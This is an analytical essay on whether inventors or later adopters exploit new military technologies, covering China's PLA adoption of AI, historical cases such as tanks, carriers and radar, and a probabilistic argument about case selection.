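Much of China's thinking about military AI began with watching the United States. Chinese officers studied American plans for autonomous weapons, as well as Project Maven, a programme that began in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically. They also paid close attention in 2016 when AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat one of the world's best Go players. The PLA has given more detail about its aims than about how units would train for them.

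### Purchases, exercises and equipment

Procurement notices are better evidence than doctrine because they show what the PLA spends money on. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found 343 contracts for AI equipment among about 66,000 Chinese military purchase records from 2020. The PLA was buying unmanned vehicles, tools for analysing intelligence, software that predicts when equipment will fail, and systems for simulation and target recognition. The centre later identified 97 different AI chips in these records, nearly all designed by American companies.

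A later study by the centre covered 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations. State defence groups won many of them, but so did young private companies and civilian universities, so military units were able to buy from outside their traditional suppliers. These figures measure interest and spending better than skill, because the PLA does not publish its most secret purchases and a notice does not show what a unit did with its software.

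Reuters found about a dozen PLA tenders in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek. That February, the state arms company Norinco showed a vehicle that used DeepSeek and could drive itself on support missions at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds, a job they thought would take human planners 48 hours. That speed is useful only if the assessments are correct, and in a simulation the system's own assumptions can determine the results.

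China has publicly shown a lot of unmanned military equipment. Its troops displayed robot dogs carrying rifles in an exercise with Cambodia in May 2024. A parade in Beijing in September 2025 included large underwater drones and unmanned combat aircraft, and two months later the air force released video of a GJ-11 stealth drone flying with a J-20. These appearances confirm that the equipment exists, but observers can learn little from them about how much of it works without an operator, or how it would perform if an enemy jammed its radio links.

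The robot dogs in Cambodia were mostly a curiosity. Public evidence that real command posts use AI is harder to find, which may reflect secrecy as much as slow adoption. Chinese defence experts have written about shortages of useful military data, unreliable networks and commanders who might trust the software too little or too much.

### What helps China, and what holds it back

China can build unmanned weapons in numbers that few countries could match. DJI, based in Shenzhen, dominates the world market for small commercial drones, and both Russia and Ukraine have used Chinese parts in their drones. The J-20 fighter shows how quickly Chinese factories can expand production once a design works. In a long war, this capacity could matter more than a few months' lead in AI models, as American shipyards mattered more than Japan's early skill with carriers in the Second World War.

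The PLA can choose among many AI suppliers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with dozens of strong Chinese ones. If one company runs out of chips or has a bad year, another can take its place. Government policy also encourages wide use of AI. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers treat AI as a general-purpose technology. They want it in factories, hospitals and public services, and they care less than American companies about building human-level general intelligence. This should give the PLA a larger supply of people and companies with practical experience with AI.

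China also has a specific military problem to solve, because the PLA trains mainly for a war over Taiwan in which the United States might intervene. A similarly specific problem helped Britain build its air defence system in the 1930s and helped the US Navy prepare its carriers for war with Japan. The PLA can design sensors, missiles and drones for one stretch of sea near its own bases, while American forces have to prepare to fight in many places.

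China's clearest material weakness is computing power. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has more than 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek. China Daily reports that Yu Xiaohui, the former president of a Chinese government research academy, said developers lose time adapting their models because different Chinese chips often use different software. These problems affect the training of leading models more than they affect weapons. A drone can use a small model, which the PLA could get from any of several companies. But a headquarters running thousands of AI agents at once would need a great deal of computing power.

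The purges may be more harmful, because they give the officers who remain a strong reason not to report failures or try anything unusual. President Xi Jinping has removed commanders of the missile force, two former defence ministers and many other senior officers, usually on charges of corruption. In January 2026 the government announced investigations of General Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior officer, and Liu Zhenli, the head of its joint staff. That left only Xi and one general in post on the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA and had seven members in 2022. Xi's purges have been far less bloody than Stalin's, however, and removing corrupt officials could improve weapons purchases.

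PLA command is centralised even without a purge. Political officers share authority with commanders, and Communist Party committees make important decisions collectively. PLA newspapers have complained for years about officers who can't judge a situation, understand their orders or deal with surprises. German officers in 1940 could change the plan and explain later, but a Chinese divisional commander seems very unlikely to switch off the radio as Rommel did.

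Finally, the PLA has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Zhang and Liu both served in the border fighting with Vietnam, so the PLA lost two of its few senior officers with combat experience when they were removed. The PLA can also learn from other countries' wars, and Defense.info's *The Learning Wars* reports that Russia has been sharing tactical lessons from Ukraine with China. These help with tasks such as jamming drones, but they come from a land war, and a crossing to Taiwan would depend much more on ships, aircraft and amphibious troops.

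### Fast following as a military skill

A country can also get better at learning from others. In *Fast Following* (2026), Mick Ryan, a retired Australian major general, says that copying, improving and fielding proven innovations quickly is a core military skill. He thinks lessons from war now spread within weeks and that Western militaries have been slow to respond.

Ryan's best example is Russia. He wrote that Ukrainian forces often innovate first, but that Russian forces have learned to follow quickly and to spread lessons through their army and industry (Ryan, 2025). He also said that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share what they learn through a network of agreements, without a formal alliance. The Lowy Institute's *Choosing not to learn* (2026) summarises another paper in which he contrasts the quick adaptation of these four countries with the slowness of Western forces.

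Ryan is right that small changes spread quickly. A soldier can copy a new drone part or radio frequency within weeks of seeing it. Organisations take longer to change. Ukraine set up a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems in 2024, and Russia followed about a year and a half later, although the two armies were fighting each other every day. Russia's example is also weaker evidence about China than Ryan's grouping implies. Russia learned quickly because its soldiers were dying and it could test each change in battle the next day.

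Goh (2026), in *Beyond Fast Followership*, argues that following is no longer enough, at least for small states, which used to wait for larger powers to develop a weapon and then buy it once it was mature. In Goh's view, when technology changes fast, how quickly a force can adapt its equipment matters more than buying it. Much of Goh's disagreement with Ryan is over definitions, since Ryan counts improving the original as part of following. Both would judge the PLA on whether its units can change software and tactics quickly, not just on whether it has new drones.

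### Prussia or the Soviet carrier fleet

China has much in common with past exploiters. The technology comes mostly from commerce, as railways did for Prussia, so China did not have to invent it or obtain all of it secretly. Like the German army of the 1920s, the PLA studied a stronger rival's ideas closely and focused on one main war. China has also shown it can reorganise its forces. In 2015 and 2016 it replaced seven regional commands with five designed for joint operations and cut 300,000 troops. In 2024 China's leaders broke up the eight-year-old force responsible for space, cyber and electronic warfare, which had disappointed them.

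Many followers acquired equipment without learning to use it well, as the Soviet Union did with its carriers. In the 1880s China bought two powerful battleships from Germany, larger than any ship Japan had, but it lost the naval war of 1894–95 to Japan. The Chinese fleet that fought was short of good ammunition and got little help from the country's other regional fleets. The PLA is also old by Horowitz's measure of organisational age, because China has neither changed regime nor lost a major war since 1949. The measure is crude, but the PLA's purges and its habit of referring decisions upwards also suggest that it may struggle to use new technology well.

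How quickly China can exploit military AI probably depends on the use. Software that finds targets, plans supplies or gives a central headquarters a better picture of the battlefield suits the way the PLA already works and threatens few careers. China has the industry to adopt these uses quickly, and it may well use some of them on a larger scale than the United States. The harder uses depend on local commanders who can change a plan when the software is wrong or the network fails. A drone with its own target-recognition model can keep flying after it loses contact with headquarters, but the officer who sent it also has to be willing to act without orders.

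## Defeat, dissatisfaction and dominance as explanations

The PLA resembles past exploiters in some ways and past failures in others, and which resemblances matter depends on why the exploiters succeeded. The popular explanation that militaries learn from defeat and grow complacent after victory fits some cases better than others. It works well for tanks, since Germany lost the First World War and then exploited a weapon that its enemies had built. But neither Japan nor the United States had lost a major war when it mastered the carrier, and Britain organised the world's best air defence only twenty years after its victory in 1918.

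### Defeat and external threat

Armed forces have good reasons to resist change. The MIT OpenCourseWare course notes *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation* point out that most armed forces go for years without a reliable test of what they can do, and that a mistake in war can destroy a fleet or an army in days. Officers therefore value an agreed doctrine, even a poor one, because everyone has to know what the others will do when fighting starts. They also have only one possible employer, which makes them protective of their organisation. The strategist Bernard Brodie thought militaries seldom object to a better weapon but struggle to see what it means for tactics and organisation.

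The political scientist Barry Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), tested two theories against Germany's blitzkrieg, Britain's air defence and France's defensive doctrine. Organisation theory predicts that a military left alone will stagnate until it fails badly or civilians force it to change. Balance-of-power theory predicts that danger will frighten politicians into examining their armed forces, and that they will dislike what they find and intervene. Posen found balance-of-power theory more useful. But politicians lack military expertise, so they need help from "mavericks", officers with unconventional ideas, as Griffin's *Military Innovation Studies* (2017) explains.

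Britain's air defence fits Posen's argument well. The RAF believed in bombing, yet according to Ruecking, Neville Chamberlain's government gave Fighter Command budget priority over Bomber Command and the other services. However, Dowding and the scientists had begun the air defence system before Chamberlain took office, so the politicians expanded a system that already had strong support inside the air force. Similarly, Hitler funded the panzer divisions, but the German army had published its manual on combined arms twelve years before he took power.

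Stephen Rosen, another political scientist, argues that failure is neither necessary nor sufficient for innovation. *Predicting Military Innovation* (Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla, 1999) reports his argument, and its study of Israel supports him on necessity. Israel won five major campaigns between 1948 and 1982, but in those years its army changed from light infantry to paratroops, then to tanks and finally to combined arms. It faced serious threats throughout, so threat explains its record better than defeat does. Defeat partly explains the move to combined arms, which followed the 1973 war, when Egyptian missiles destroyed many Israeli tanks that had attacked without infantry.

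Defeat is clearly not enough to make a country exploit a new military technology. Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria lost the First World War too, and the peace treaties limited their armies to 30,000, 35,000 and 20,000 men and banned them from having tanks. Hungary and Bulgaria also badly wanted their lost territory back. None of the three developed an armoured force that changed a campaign, because they had neither the money nor the industry. After losing to Japan in 1895, China formed some modern army units but did not build a fleet that could challenge Japan again.

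A defeated army can also learn the wrong lesson. France reformed its army after losing to Prussia in 1871, and by 1914 it had a doctrine of all-out attack, which *The Sources of Military Doctrine* calls offence "to the limit". That August, French infantry attacked machine guns and modern artillery and suffered terrible losses.

### Promotion, culture and age

Rosen thinks officers can innovate without a defeat or pressure from politicians. As Isaacson and colleagues describe his account, innovation requires senior officers with a new idea of how to fight, younger officers who want reform, and new career paths that let the younger ones win promotion. Griffin adds that the reformers must win an argument within their own service over what Rosen calls a new theory of victory. This is slow because a lieutenant who believes in the new weapon needs decades to become an admiral.

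The American carriers fit Rosen's theory best. Van Tol stresses that Moffett ran the Bureau of Aeronautics for twelve years, long enough to protect Reeves from interference and influence the promotion of junior officers. But Posen's supporters can fairly point out that Congress reserved the command of carriers for aviators. Moffett also spent much of his time cultivating members of Congress, and he even supported popular films about naval flying. American officers could take their case to politicians in a way that British officers could not, so the two theories describe different parts of the same process.

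Rosen's theory fits the British tank case less well. Tank officers had their own corps, with its own promotions, and the head of the army encouraged them, but they developed a method that failed in the desert. Rosen could answer that his theory explains whether a military innovates, not whether the innovation is good. According to Kuo, Rosen searched hard for clear cases of bad innovation in the American armed forces and found none. The British case suggests that he might have found some outside the United States.

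Elizabeth Kier, who studied the French and British armies between the wars, puts more weight on culture and domestic politics. In her account, politicians first decide how to organise the army, considering how their choice will affect who holds power at home. Officers then draw on their own beliefs to choose a doctrine they think will work with that army.

France is her main example. Many French politicians on the left feared that a professional army might turn against the republic, and in 1928 France cut conscript service to one year. French officers were convinced that one-year conscripts could only defend, or attack very slowly under tight control. Other armies had attacked successfully with soldiers who had little training, so the belief came partly from culture.

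Kier also blames the poor performance of Britain's army on officers who cared more about drill and ceremony than about technical skill. Kuo replies that every head of the army between the wars accepted mechanisation, and that most cavalry officers tried to make it succeed once it came, if only to save their regiments. Isaacson and colleagues leave culture out of their framework because they doubt it can predict much. Their doubt is reasonable, since a student of RAF culture in 1934 would have predicted a great bomber force and weak air defence, and would have been wrong about both.

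CIMSEC's *Leading Military Innovation, Past and Present* describes how organisations can become rigid with age, as Horowitz expects. In its account, they create rules to become more efficient, and the rules then multiply until they get in the way. But the US Navy's success with carriers means age can't be decisive.

### Aims, commitments and past spending

A revisionist state, one that wants to overturn the existing distribution of territory or power, has reason to exploit new weapons. It expects to attack, and because its likely enemies are often richer or have more allies, it would probably lose a long war. It therefore looks for weapons that might bring a quick victory, and it is willing to pay for them. In 1937, according to Ruecking, Japan spent 28 per cent of its national income on its armed forces and Germany 23 per cent, while Britain spent less than 6 per cent.

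Italy is the best counterexample. It wanted a new Roman empire in the Mediterranean and spent 14 per cent, more than twice the British share, but it exploited none of the new weapons. In early 1941 a much smaller British force destroyed its army in Libya. A state's aims seem to be a better guide to which weapons it will value than to how well it will use them. Germany and Japan wanted to take territory and invested in panzer divisions and carriers, while Britain wanted to keep what it had and invested in air defence.

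Britain's army also had both the growing commitments and the shrinking resources that Kuo blames for harmful innovation. In his theory, an army with only one of these problems has time to test new ideas and drop the bad ones. Kuo gives two German examples. General Hans von Seeckt wanted a small professional army that would strike before the enemy had mobilised, but the army lost faith in this idea during the crisis of 1923, when French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr. The army also considered using guerrillas to delay an invasion, but dropped the idea after they failed in exercises between 1927 and 1929.

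Kuo's theory has the advantage of applying to each service separately. When Britain began to rearm in the 1930s, most of the new money went to the air force and the navy. This could help explain why Britain produced an excellent air defence system but a poor armoured force. But the theory is mainly about why innovation goes wrong, and is much less help in explaining why anyone succeeds.

An incumbent may also hesitate because of sunk costs, money it has already spent and cannot recover. Although it should in principle ignore these costs, the old equipment still works, officers have built careers on it, and parliaments dislike paying twice. Britain's early carriers made it hesitate in this way, and van Tol shows that the Americans only narrowly avoided the same problem. In 1927 a US Navy board recommended buying five small carriers of a design that proved unsatisfactory, but the navy built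 only one, *Ranger*. Ten years later, senior officers opposed buying carrier aircraft in large numbers because new models were appearing so quickly.

Sunk costs in existing weapons usually delay new ones rather than prevent them. Weiss (2017), in *How to become a first mover*, traces the development of military drones in Israel and the United States from the 1970s. Security threats made both countries interested in drones, and both had the capacity to build them. Existing weapons delayed the work but did not stop it. The Royal Navy had more to lose than any other navy when it built HMS *Dreadnought*, but it went ahead because British shipyards could replace the old fleet faster than any rival could build a new one.

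### How the explanations fit six cases

In the table below, "fit" means the explanation would have led us to expect what happened. British tanks between the wars are the one failure. The last two explanations combine parts of the others. A defined opponent is a particular state that a service plans and trains to fight. A single owner is an organisation that controls the new weapon and everything the weapon needs to work.

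| Explanation | German tanks | British tanks | Japanese carriers | American carriers | British radar | British battleships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent defeat | Fit | Fit | Misfit: had beaten Russia | Misfit: had lost no major war | Misfit: won in 1918 | Misfit: undefeated at sea |
| External threat | Fit | Misfit: army lagged as Germany rearmed | Fit | Unclear | Fit | Fit |
| Promotion for the weapon's backers | Fit | Misfit: tank officers had their own corps | Unclear | Fit | Unclear | Unclear |
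| Culture and domestic politics | Fit | Unclear | Unclear | Fit | Misfit: RAF believed in bombers | Fit |
| Age of the organisation | Fit | Fit | Unclear | Misfit: old, but mastered carriers | Unclear | Unclear |
| Commitments and resources | Unclear | Fit | Unclear | Unclear | Fit | Unclear |
| Revisionist aims | Fit | Fit | Fit | Misfit: content with its position | Misfit: wanted to keep its empire | Misfit: already dominant |
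| Sunk costs | Fit | Unclear | Misfit: rebuilt two unsuitable carriers | Unclear | Fit | Misfit: had the most ships to lose |
| Defined opponent | Fit | Fit | Fit | Fit | Fit | Fit |
| Single owner | Fit | Fit | Fit | Fit | Fit | Fit |

Many of the marks are unclear because radar and the dreadnought helped fighter squadrons and battleship crews do jobs they already had, so neither weapon required new careers or a flexible young organisation. Japan is hard to score on promotion because its navy had influential airmen but gave command of the Pearl Harbor attack to Admiral Chuichi Nagumo, a torpedo specialist. The dreadnought is a difficult case for Kuo because Fisher was under orders to save money, but new understandings with Japan and France had reduced the threats the navy had to guard against.

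Defeat is the weakest explanation, failing to fit four of the six cases. Threat fails to fit only one, and Posen could reasonably dispute that one. Germany's rearmament did frighten British politicians, but they feared bombers most, so they gave the money to the air force. Griffin similarly observes that militaries take most interest in innovation when they feel vulnerable, and a state can feel vulnerable without losing a war.

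### A defined opponent and a single owner

The two perfect rows in the table are suspect, because anyone who already knows how the six cases turned out can find an opponent and an owner in the successful ones. But there are good reasons to think the opponent and the owner both matter.

A defined opponent gives planners a measurable problem, so they can test whether an idea solves it. British scientists knew how far away they had to detect a bomber, and American officers knew how much ocean lay between Hawaii and Japan. Planners don't have to understand the opponent well. Van Tol says the Americans knew so little about Japanese carriers that their war games usually gave Japan's aircraft the same characteristics as American ones. He also distinguishes an enemy from a rival: the US Navy planned for war against Japan, while competition with Britain drove much of its early engineering.

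Van Tol also writes that the 1920s had "no clear enemy", which seems to contradict this. Probably few politicians expected a war with Japan, but the navy planned for one anyway. The British army was much less certain whom it would fight. Ruecking describes British forces as so unsure of their future enemies that they even considered the United States, and at one point the government insisted that the army would never fight on the Continent again. Tank officers could hardly judge whether their ideas would work without knowing whom they would fight, or where.

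Ownership matters because new weapons rarely work alone. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, innovations that cross the boundary between two services, such as air support for armies and long-range patrols over the Atlantic, are likely to be especially difficult. Each service depends on the other but can't give it orders. The Royal Tank Corps owned the tanks but not the infantry, artillery or aircraft they needed. A panzer division had tanks, infantry and artillery under one commander, but not aircraft.

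Cases outside the table are a better test. The Royal Navy saw Japan as its main enemy for much of the period between the wars, but the RAF controlled the navy's aircraft, and the navy fell behind in naval aviation. This is the clearest evidence that a defined opponent is not enough to ensure that a military exploits a new technology. Germany's radar was excellent, but the services competed over it and no single headquarters ran the whole air defence until 1944.

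France after 1918 is harder to explain. War on the Rocks, a defence website, describes the French army as innovative and aggressive by the end of the First World War but unable to innovate between the wars. Yet no army had a more obvious opponent. No branch had both the authority and the motive to develop large armoured formations, because France put its tanks under the infantry in 1920 and the cavalry later built up its own mechanised force. But France did put great effort into preparing for war with Germany. It planned to fight a long war behind strong fortifications, which would spare French lives and give Britain time to mobilise. Having a defined opponent focused France's efforts, but on a plan better suited to the fighting of 1916 than to that of 1940.

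The Soviet Union in 1941 clearly does not fit the pattern. It had likely enemies on both borders and, until Stalin's purges, a strong armoured force. Having an opponent and an organisation responsible for the new technology is of little use if the political leadership destroys that organisation.

### What is left for defeat

People who think defeat matters most can reply that losing gave Germany both its opponent and its well-organised armoured force. The peace settlement gave it grievances against France and Poland, destroyed its old equipment and forced the army to keep only its 4,000 best officers. Defeat also made it easier to be honest about the war. Ruecking says the German army promptly began a thorough review of the war, while the British army took 14 years to start one and then toned it down.

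Those who see defeat as the cause can also point to changes made during wars. The British army changed its methods after Gazala, the US Navy after its losses around Guadalcanal and the Red Army after the disasters of 1941. In each case, a few months of defeat changed their methods more than years of peacetime exercises had. This is the strongest evidence for defeat as a cause, but these forces also had a clearly defined opponent, and the space and industry to survive long enough to learn. France was taught much the same lesson in May 1940 but had no time to apply it.

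The best reply is that other states got the same benefits without losing a war. The US Navy identified its likely opponent from the geography of the Pacific, and war games and exercises in which senior officers could lose kept its assessments honest. The range and speed of German bombers gave Britain a specific problem to solve. Defeat and revisionist aims are therefore best understood as helpful but not essential. Like having little old equipment to protect, they make it easier to choose an opponent and give up old habits. Money and industry are closer to being necessary, as Hungary and Bulgaria show.

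Rosen's promotion paths are best treated as part of ownership, because an organisation will not look after a weapon for long if its officers can't build a career on it. Kuo's theory is still useful for showing how an owner can go wrong when it is short of money. Culture helps to explain France's choices, but it is hard to use for prediction.

A defined opponent and a single owner explain more of these cases than defeat does, but both ideas are vague enough to be adjusted to fit the outcome. A stricter version would set two tests before looking at the results. The first is whether the service had a war plan against a named state for at least five years before the war. The second is whether one headquarters controlled the weapon, its crews and the other forces it depended on. The US Navy passes both. The Royal Navy's carriers and France's tanks pass the first but fail the second. The panzer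 divisions, the most famous exploiters, come close on the second but depended on another service for their bombers, so they pass only if the test accepts good cooperation as well as ownership.

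## Whether the pattern survives a fair count of cases

All these explanations assume that inventors tend to lose out to other states, but the pattern may only appear because people remember the surprising cases. Historians want to know why Japan used carriers to sink British ships after Britain had built the first carriers, but nobody needs a theory to explain why the United States both built the atomic bomb and dropped it.

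A made-up example shows how much selective retelling could distort the count. Suppose that inventors exploit 12 out of 20 new weapons, and other states exploit the remaining eight. If writers retell three-quarters of the surprising cases, in which the inventor lost out, but only one in six of the others, readers hear about six inventors who lost out and two who did not. They conclude that inventors lose out 75 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 40 per cent.

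The carrier is such a familiar example that Horowitz and Shira Pindyck used it to explain what a military innovation is, according to The World's *Unmaking modern strategy* (2022). The tank, the other favourite example, comes from the same country and the same twenty years. The two failures also shared several causes, such as a shortage of money and the RAF's neglect of both the army and the navy, so together they are not much better evidence than a single case.

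### How researchers choose their cases

Scholars of military innovation also tend to pick cases by how they turned out. Adam Grissom reviewed the field in 2006 and found that "only reforms that produce greater military effectiveness are studied as innovations", as Kuo reports. Some later writers included better performance in their definition of innovation, which ruled out harmful innovations. *All the Ships that Never Sank*, a 2020 conference paper, argues that the field has "severe selection bias", the error that arises when researchers choose cases in a way related to the outcome they are studying.

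Rosen found no clear cases of bad innovation in the American armed forces and thought their mistakes all came from failing to innovate. But a service that backs the wrong idea has usually also failed to back the right one, so almost any mistake fits that description. Most accounts treat British tanks as a failure to innovate, while Kuo treats them as a harmful innovation. His dissertation, *Military Magic*, also looks at American cases, including the pentomic division of the 1950s, which the army designed for atomic battlefields and replaced within a few years.

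Horowitz and Pindyck searched much more widely, collecting 60 cases from 73 books and articles, but they could find only cases that other scholars had already chosen to study. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, point out that the review never mentions electricity, which gave armed forces radio, searchlights and a way to drive submarines under water. They also describe a case that fits the popular story. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak for it to take full advantage of electrification. This case is much less famous than the tank, perhaps because nobody expected Russia to lead.

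Many weapons were invented but never exploited by anyone. War on the Rocks lists several, including nuclear-powered bombers and the US Navy's flying aircraft carriers of the 1930s, which were airships that launched fighters. Any comparison of inventors and exploiters leaves such weapons out, which makes inventing look more advantageous than it is. Telling mostly surprising stories has the opposite effect.

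The bias also depends on who tells the stories. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) argues that historical accounts of how technology brought victory strengthen the American military's faith in technical solutions. Someone who grew up on those accounts would probably expect inventors to win.

### The Prussian rifle and the British railway

Prussia won its war against Austria in 1866 with a rifle invented at home and railways, which were invented in Britain. Its geography gave it good reason to look for new methods. *War, Technology, and Industrial Change, 1850–1914* describes how Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, worried that Prussia was flat, had no natural frontiers, and was separated from its Rhineland territories by other German states.

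The Prussian infantry carried Dreyse's needle gun, which loaded from the rear. A soldier could reload it lying down and fire several shots in the time an Austrian needed to fire one from his muzzle-loading rifle. Prussian troops had been receiving needle guns since 1848, yet according to War History Online's *Dreyse Needle-Gun*, no other army had adopted such a rifle before the war.

Britain built the first railways, finishing the Stockton to Darlington line in 1825 and opening the Liverpool to Manchester line in 1830. In 1866 Moltke used five railway lines to bring the Prussian armies to the frontier, while the Austrians depended mainly on one.

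Prussia had owned the rifle and the railways for years without fighting very differently. *Weapons and Warfare* says they remained "within a traditional framework" in 1860, until Moltke developed new ways to use them and the war minister, Albrecht von Roon, reorganised the army. *The Prusso-German RMA, 1840–1871* (RMA stands for "revolution in military affairs") calls Prussia an almost classic model of technology setting off wider military change.

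Within days of the decisive battle at Königgrätz, every army in Europe was rushing to buy breech-loading rifles. Overy (2024), in *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, describes this sort of "catch-up" as central to military affairs for thousands of years. By 1870 the French had the Chassepot, a better rifle than the Prussians had, but they still lost. According to Weapons and Warfare, the general staff gave Prussia a more lasting advantage than any weapon. Other countries copied the general staff too, but none gave theirs as much power.

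The needle gun clearly benefited its inventor. The railway fits the popular story, since Britain built it first and others exploited it, but Prussia may not have been the earliest exploiter. The National Interest notes that both sides in the American Civil War of 1861–65 used railways to move and supply large armies.

### American guided bombs and stealth aircraft

During the Cold War, the United States relied on advanced technology to make up for the Soviet Union's larger forces. The U.S. Naval Institute explains that nuclear weapons did this at first, but American planners needed something else after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The laser-guided bomb and the stealth aircraft were two of the results.

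A laser-guided bomb steers towards the reflection of a laser aimed at its target. The United States first used such bombs in Vietnam in 1968. According to The National Interest, American aircraft dropped about 9,000 of them on Southeast Asia during the Linebacker operations of 1972, roughly as many as in the Gulf War of 1991. The 1972 bombing helped stop a North Vietnamese invasion of the South, but North Vietnam won the war three years later.

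Whether the United States invented the guided bomb depends on the definition. In September 1943 a German aircraft sank the Italian battleship *Roma* with a bomb that a crew member steered by radio. If any guided bomb counts, Germany invented the weapon and the United States exploited it, so the case counts the other way.

The first stealth aircraft, the F-117, entered service in 1983. Its designers used equations that a Soviet physicist had published, but the United States built the aircraft and so counts as the inventor. F-117s attacked Baghdad on the first night of the Gulf War, and none was lost in the campaign. No other country had a stealth aircraft in service until China introduced the J-20 in 2017. It is less clear that the United States counts as an exploiter, because the American-led coalition was so much stronger than Iraq that it would surely have won without stealth, though more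 slowly and with heavier losses.

### Fifteen cases

The table below applies the same five questions to fifteen weapons and tools. Dates under "Inventor" are for first fielding, and dates under "Exploiter" are for the campaign that mattered. Tanks appear twice because Britain exploited them in one role and Germany in another.

| Case | Inventor | Exploiter | How it spread | Lag | Did the exploiter win the war? | Same state? |
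|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway | Britain, 1825 | Prussia, 1866 | Trade | Almost none | Yes | No |
| Needle gun | Prussia, 1848 | Prussia, 1866 | Imitation | About 18 years | Yes | Yes |
| Sea-going ironclad | France, 1860 | None | Observation and own designs | 14 months | No war | No exploiter |
| Submarine | France or United States | Germany, 1914–18 | Foreign engineers and own work | About 6 years | No | No |
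| Military aeroplane | United States, 1909 | France and Britain, 1914 | Demonstrations and licences | About 1 year | Yes | No |
| Dreadnought | Britain, 1906 | Britain, 1914–18 | Own designs | Almost 3 years | Yes | Yes |
| Tanks supporting infantry | Britain, 1916 | Britain, 1918 | Capture and own designs | About 18 months | Yes | Yes |
| Tanks in armoured formations | Britain, 1927 | Germany, 1940 | Publications and observation | 8 years | No | No |
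| Aircraft carrier | Britain, 1918 | Japan, 1941–42 | Training mission | At least 4 years | No | No |
| Air defence radar | United States, Germany or Britain | Britain, 1940 | Independent invention | Over 5 years for the organisation | Yes | Unclear |
| Magnetron radar | Japan or Britain | Britain and United States, 1943 | Gift to an ally, capture by a rival | About 3 years | Yes | Unclear |
| Jet fighter | Germany and Britain, 1944 | Soviet Union, in part, 1950–51 | Sale and captured designs | 2–5 years | Draw | Unclear |
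| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | United States, 1945 | Spying and own work | 4 years to the first Soviet test, 6 to the first Soviet air drop | Yes | Yes |
| Laser-guided bomb | United States, 1968 | United States, 1972 | Own designs | Probably under 10 years | No | Yes |
| Stealth aircraft | United States, 1983 | United States, 1991 | Own research and hacking | 34 years | Yes | Yes |

The aeroplane also supports the popular story. As The National Interest points out, Americans led the world in aviation in the first years of the twentieth century but had fallen well behind several European countries by the time they entered the First World War. French and British airmen had already helped stop the German advance on Paris in September 1914 by reporting where the columns were going.

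The inventor was also the exploiter in six cases, and another state was the exploiter in five. Three cases are unclear, and the ironclad had no exploiter. The cases with a clear exploiter therefore split almost evenly, which does not support a rule that inventors lose.

The split changes a good deal if we settle the doubtful entries differently:

- To be as harsh as possible on inventors, we can give all three unclear cases to other states and credit Germany with the guided bomb. We can also say that the dreadnought and the stealth aircraft never changed a campaign. Inventors then exploit three of the 12 remaining cases, or 25 per cent.
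- To be as kind as possible, we can say that Britain invented both kinds of radar and that its attack on Taranto made it the first exploiter of the carrier. We can also drop the jet fighter for lack of a real exploiter. Inventors then exploit nine of 13, or 69 per cent.

Even this range understates the uncertainty, because the list is not a random sample. Most of the cases are famous, and some are included because they contradict the popular story. It is also unclear what counts as a new weapon. If a much better battleship does, then perhaps the B-29 bomber does too, which would add another American success. A fair count would start with a list of every new type of weapon that the major powers fielded in a given period, including the useless ones, written before anyone looked up who gained.

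The cases are not independent either. Prussia used the needle gun and the railway in the same war, and all the American successes date from 1945 or later, when the United States was the world's richest country. In three of the five cases where another state exploited the invention, the inventor was British, so the table could almost be read as a comparison of the United States and Britain.

### Why inventors can usually lose even when inventing helps

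Even if a fair count showed that the exploiter was usually someone other than the inventor, it would not follow that inventing is a disadvantage. An inventor could have a better chance than any single rival and still usually lose to one of them, because it has so many rivals. The favourite in a large horse race usually loses for the same reason.

Imagine six powers that could all exploit a new weapon. If inventing made no difference, each would have one chance in six, and the inventor would be the exploiter only 17 per cent of the time. Now suppose that inventing helps a lot, making the inventor three times as likely to be the exploiter as any one of the others. The calculation goes as follows:

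1. Give the inventor three shares of the total chance and each of the other five powers one share.
2. That makes eight shares, so the inventor's chance is 3/8, or 37.5 per cent.
3. The other five have 5/8 between them, so someone other than the inventor is the exploiter in 62.5 per cent of cases.

If there are n powers and the inventor is k times as likely to succeed as each of the others, the inventor's chance of success is k / (k + n − 1).

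| Number of capable powers | Inventor's chance if inventing makes no difference | Inventor's chance if it is three times as likely as each other power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 33% | 60% |
| 4 | 25% | 50% |
| 6 | 17% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 25% |

The same formula can be used in reverse to estimate the inventor's advantage from the fifteen cases. If there were usually about six capable powers, six inventor successes in 11 clear cases would make the inventor six times as likely to succeed as each of the others. Even the harshest reading, three successes in 12, gives a ratio of about 1.7. The record would be evidence that inventing was harmful only if inventors succeeded less than one time in six. But the number of capable powers varied, and only three navies had a serious chance of exploiting the carrier. With three powers, the harshest reading would put inventors slightly below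 the one-in-three success rate expected if all had an equal chance.

The number of powers matters most when someone applies this history to a contest between two. In the six-power example, each follower has only a 12.5 per cent chance, and the followers do well as a group because there are five of them. With a single follower and the same threefold advantage, the inventor becomes the exploiter three times out of four. So even if inventing helped equally in both cases, "inventors usually lose" could be true of Europe in the 1930s and false of the United States and China.

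A single follower may, however, be stronger than the average of five. Germany was always more likely to exploit the tank than Italy was. If the remaining follower is twice as capable as the average one, the inventor has three shares out of five, or 60 per cent. If it is three times as capable, the inventor has no advantage. The calculation therefore can't be used to predict who will win a two-power contest, but it removes one common reason for expecting the follower to win.

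### What business researchers learned from failed pioneers

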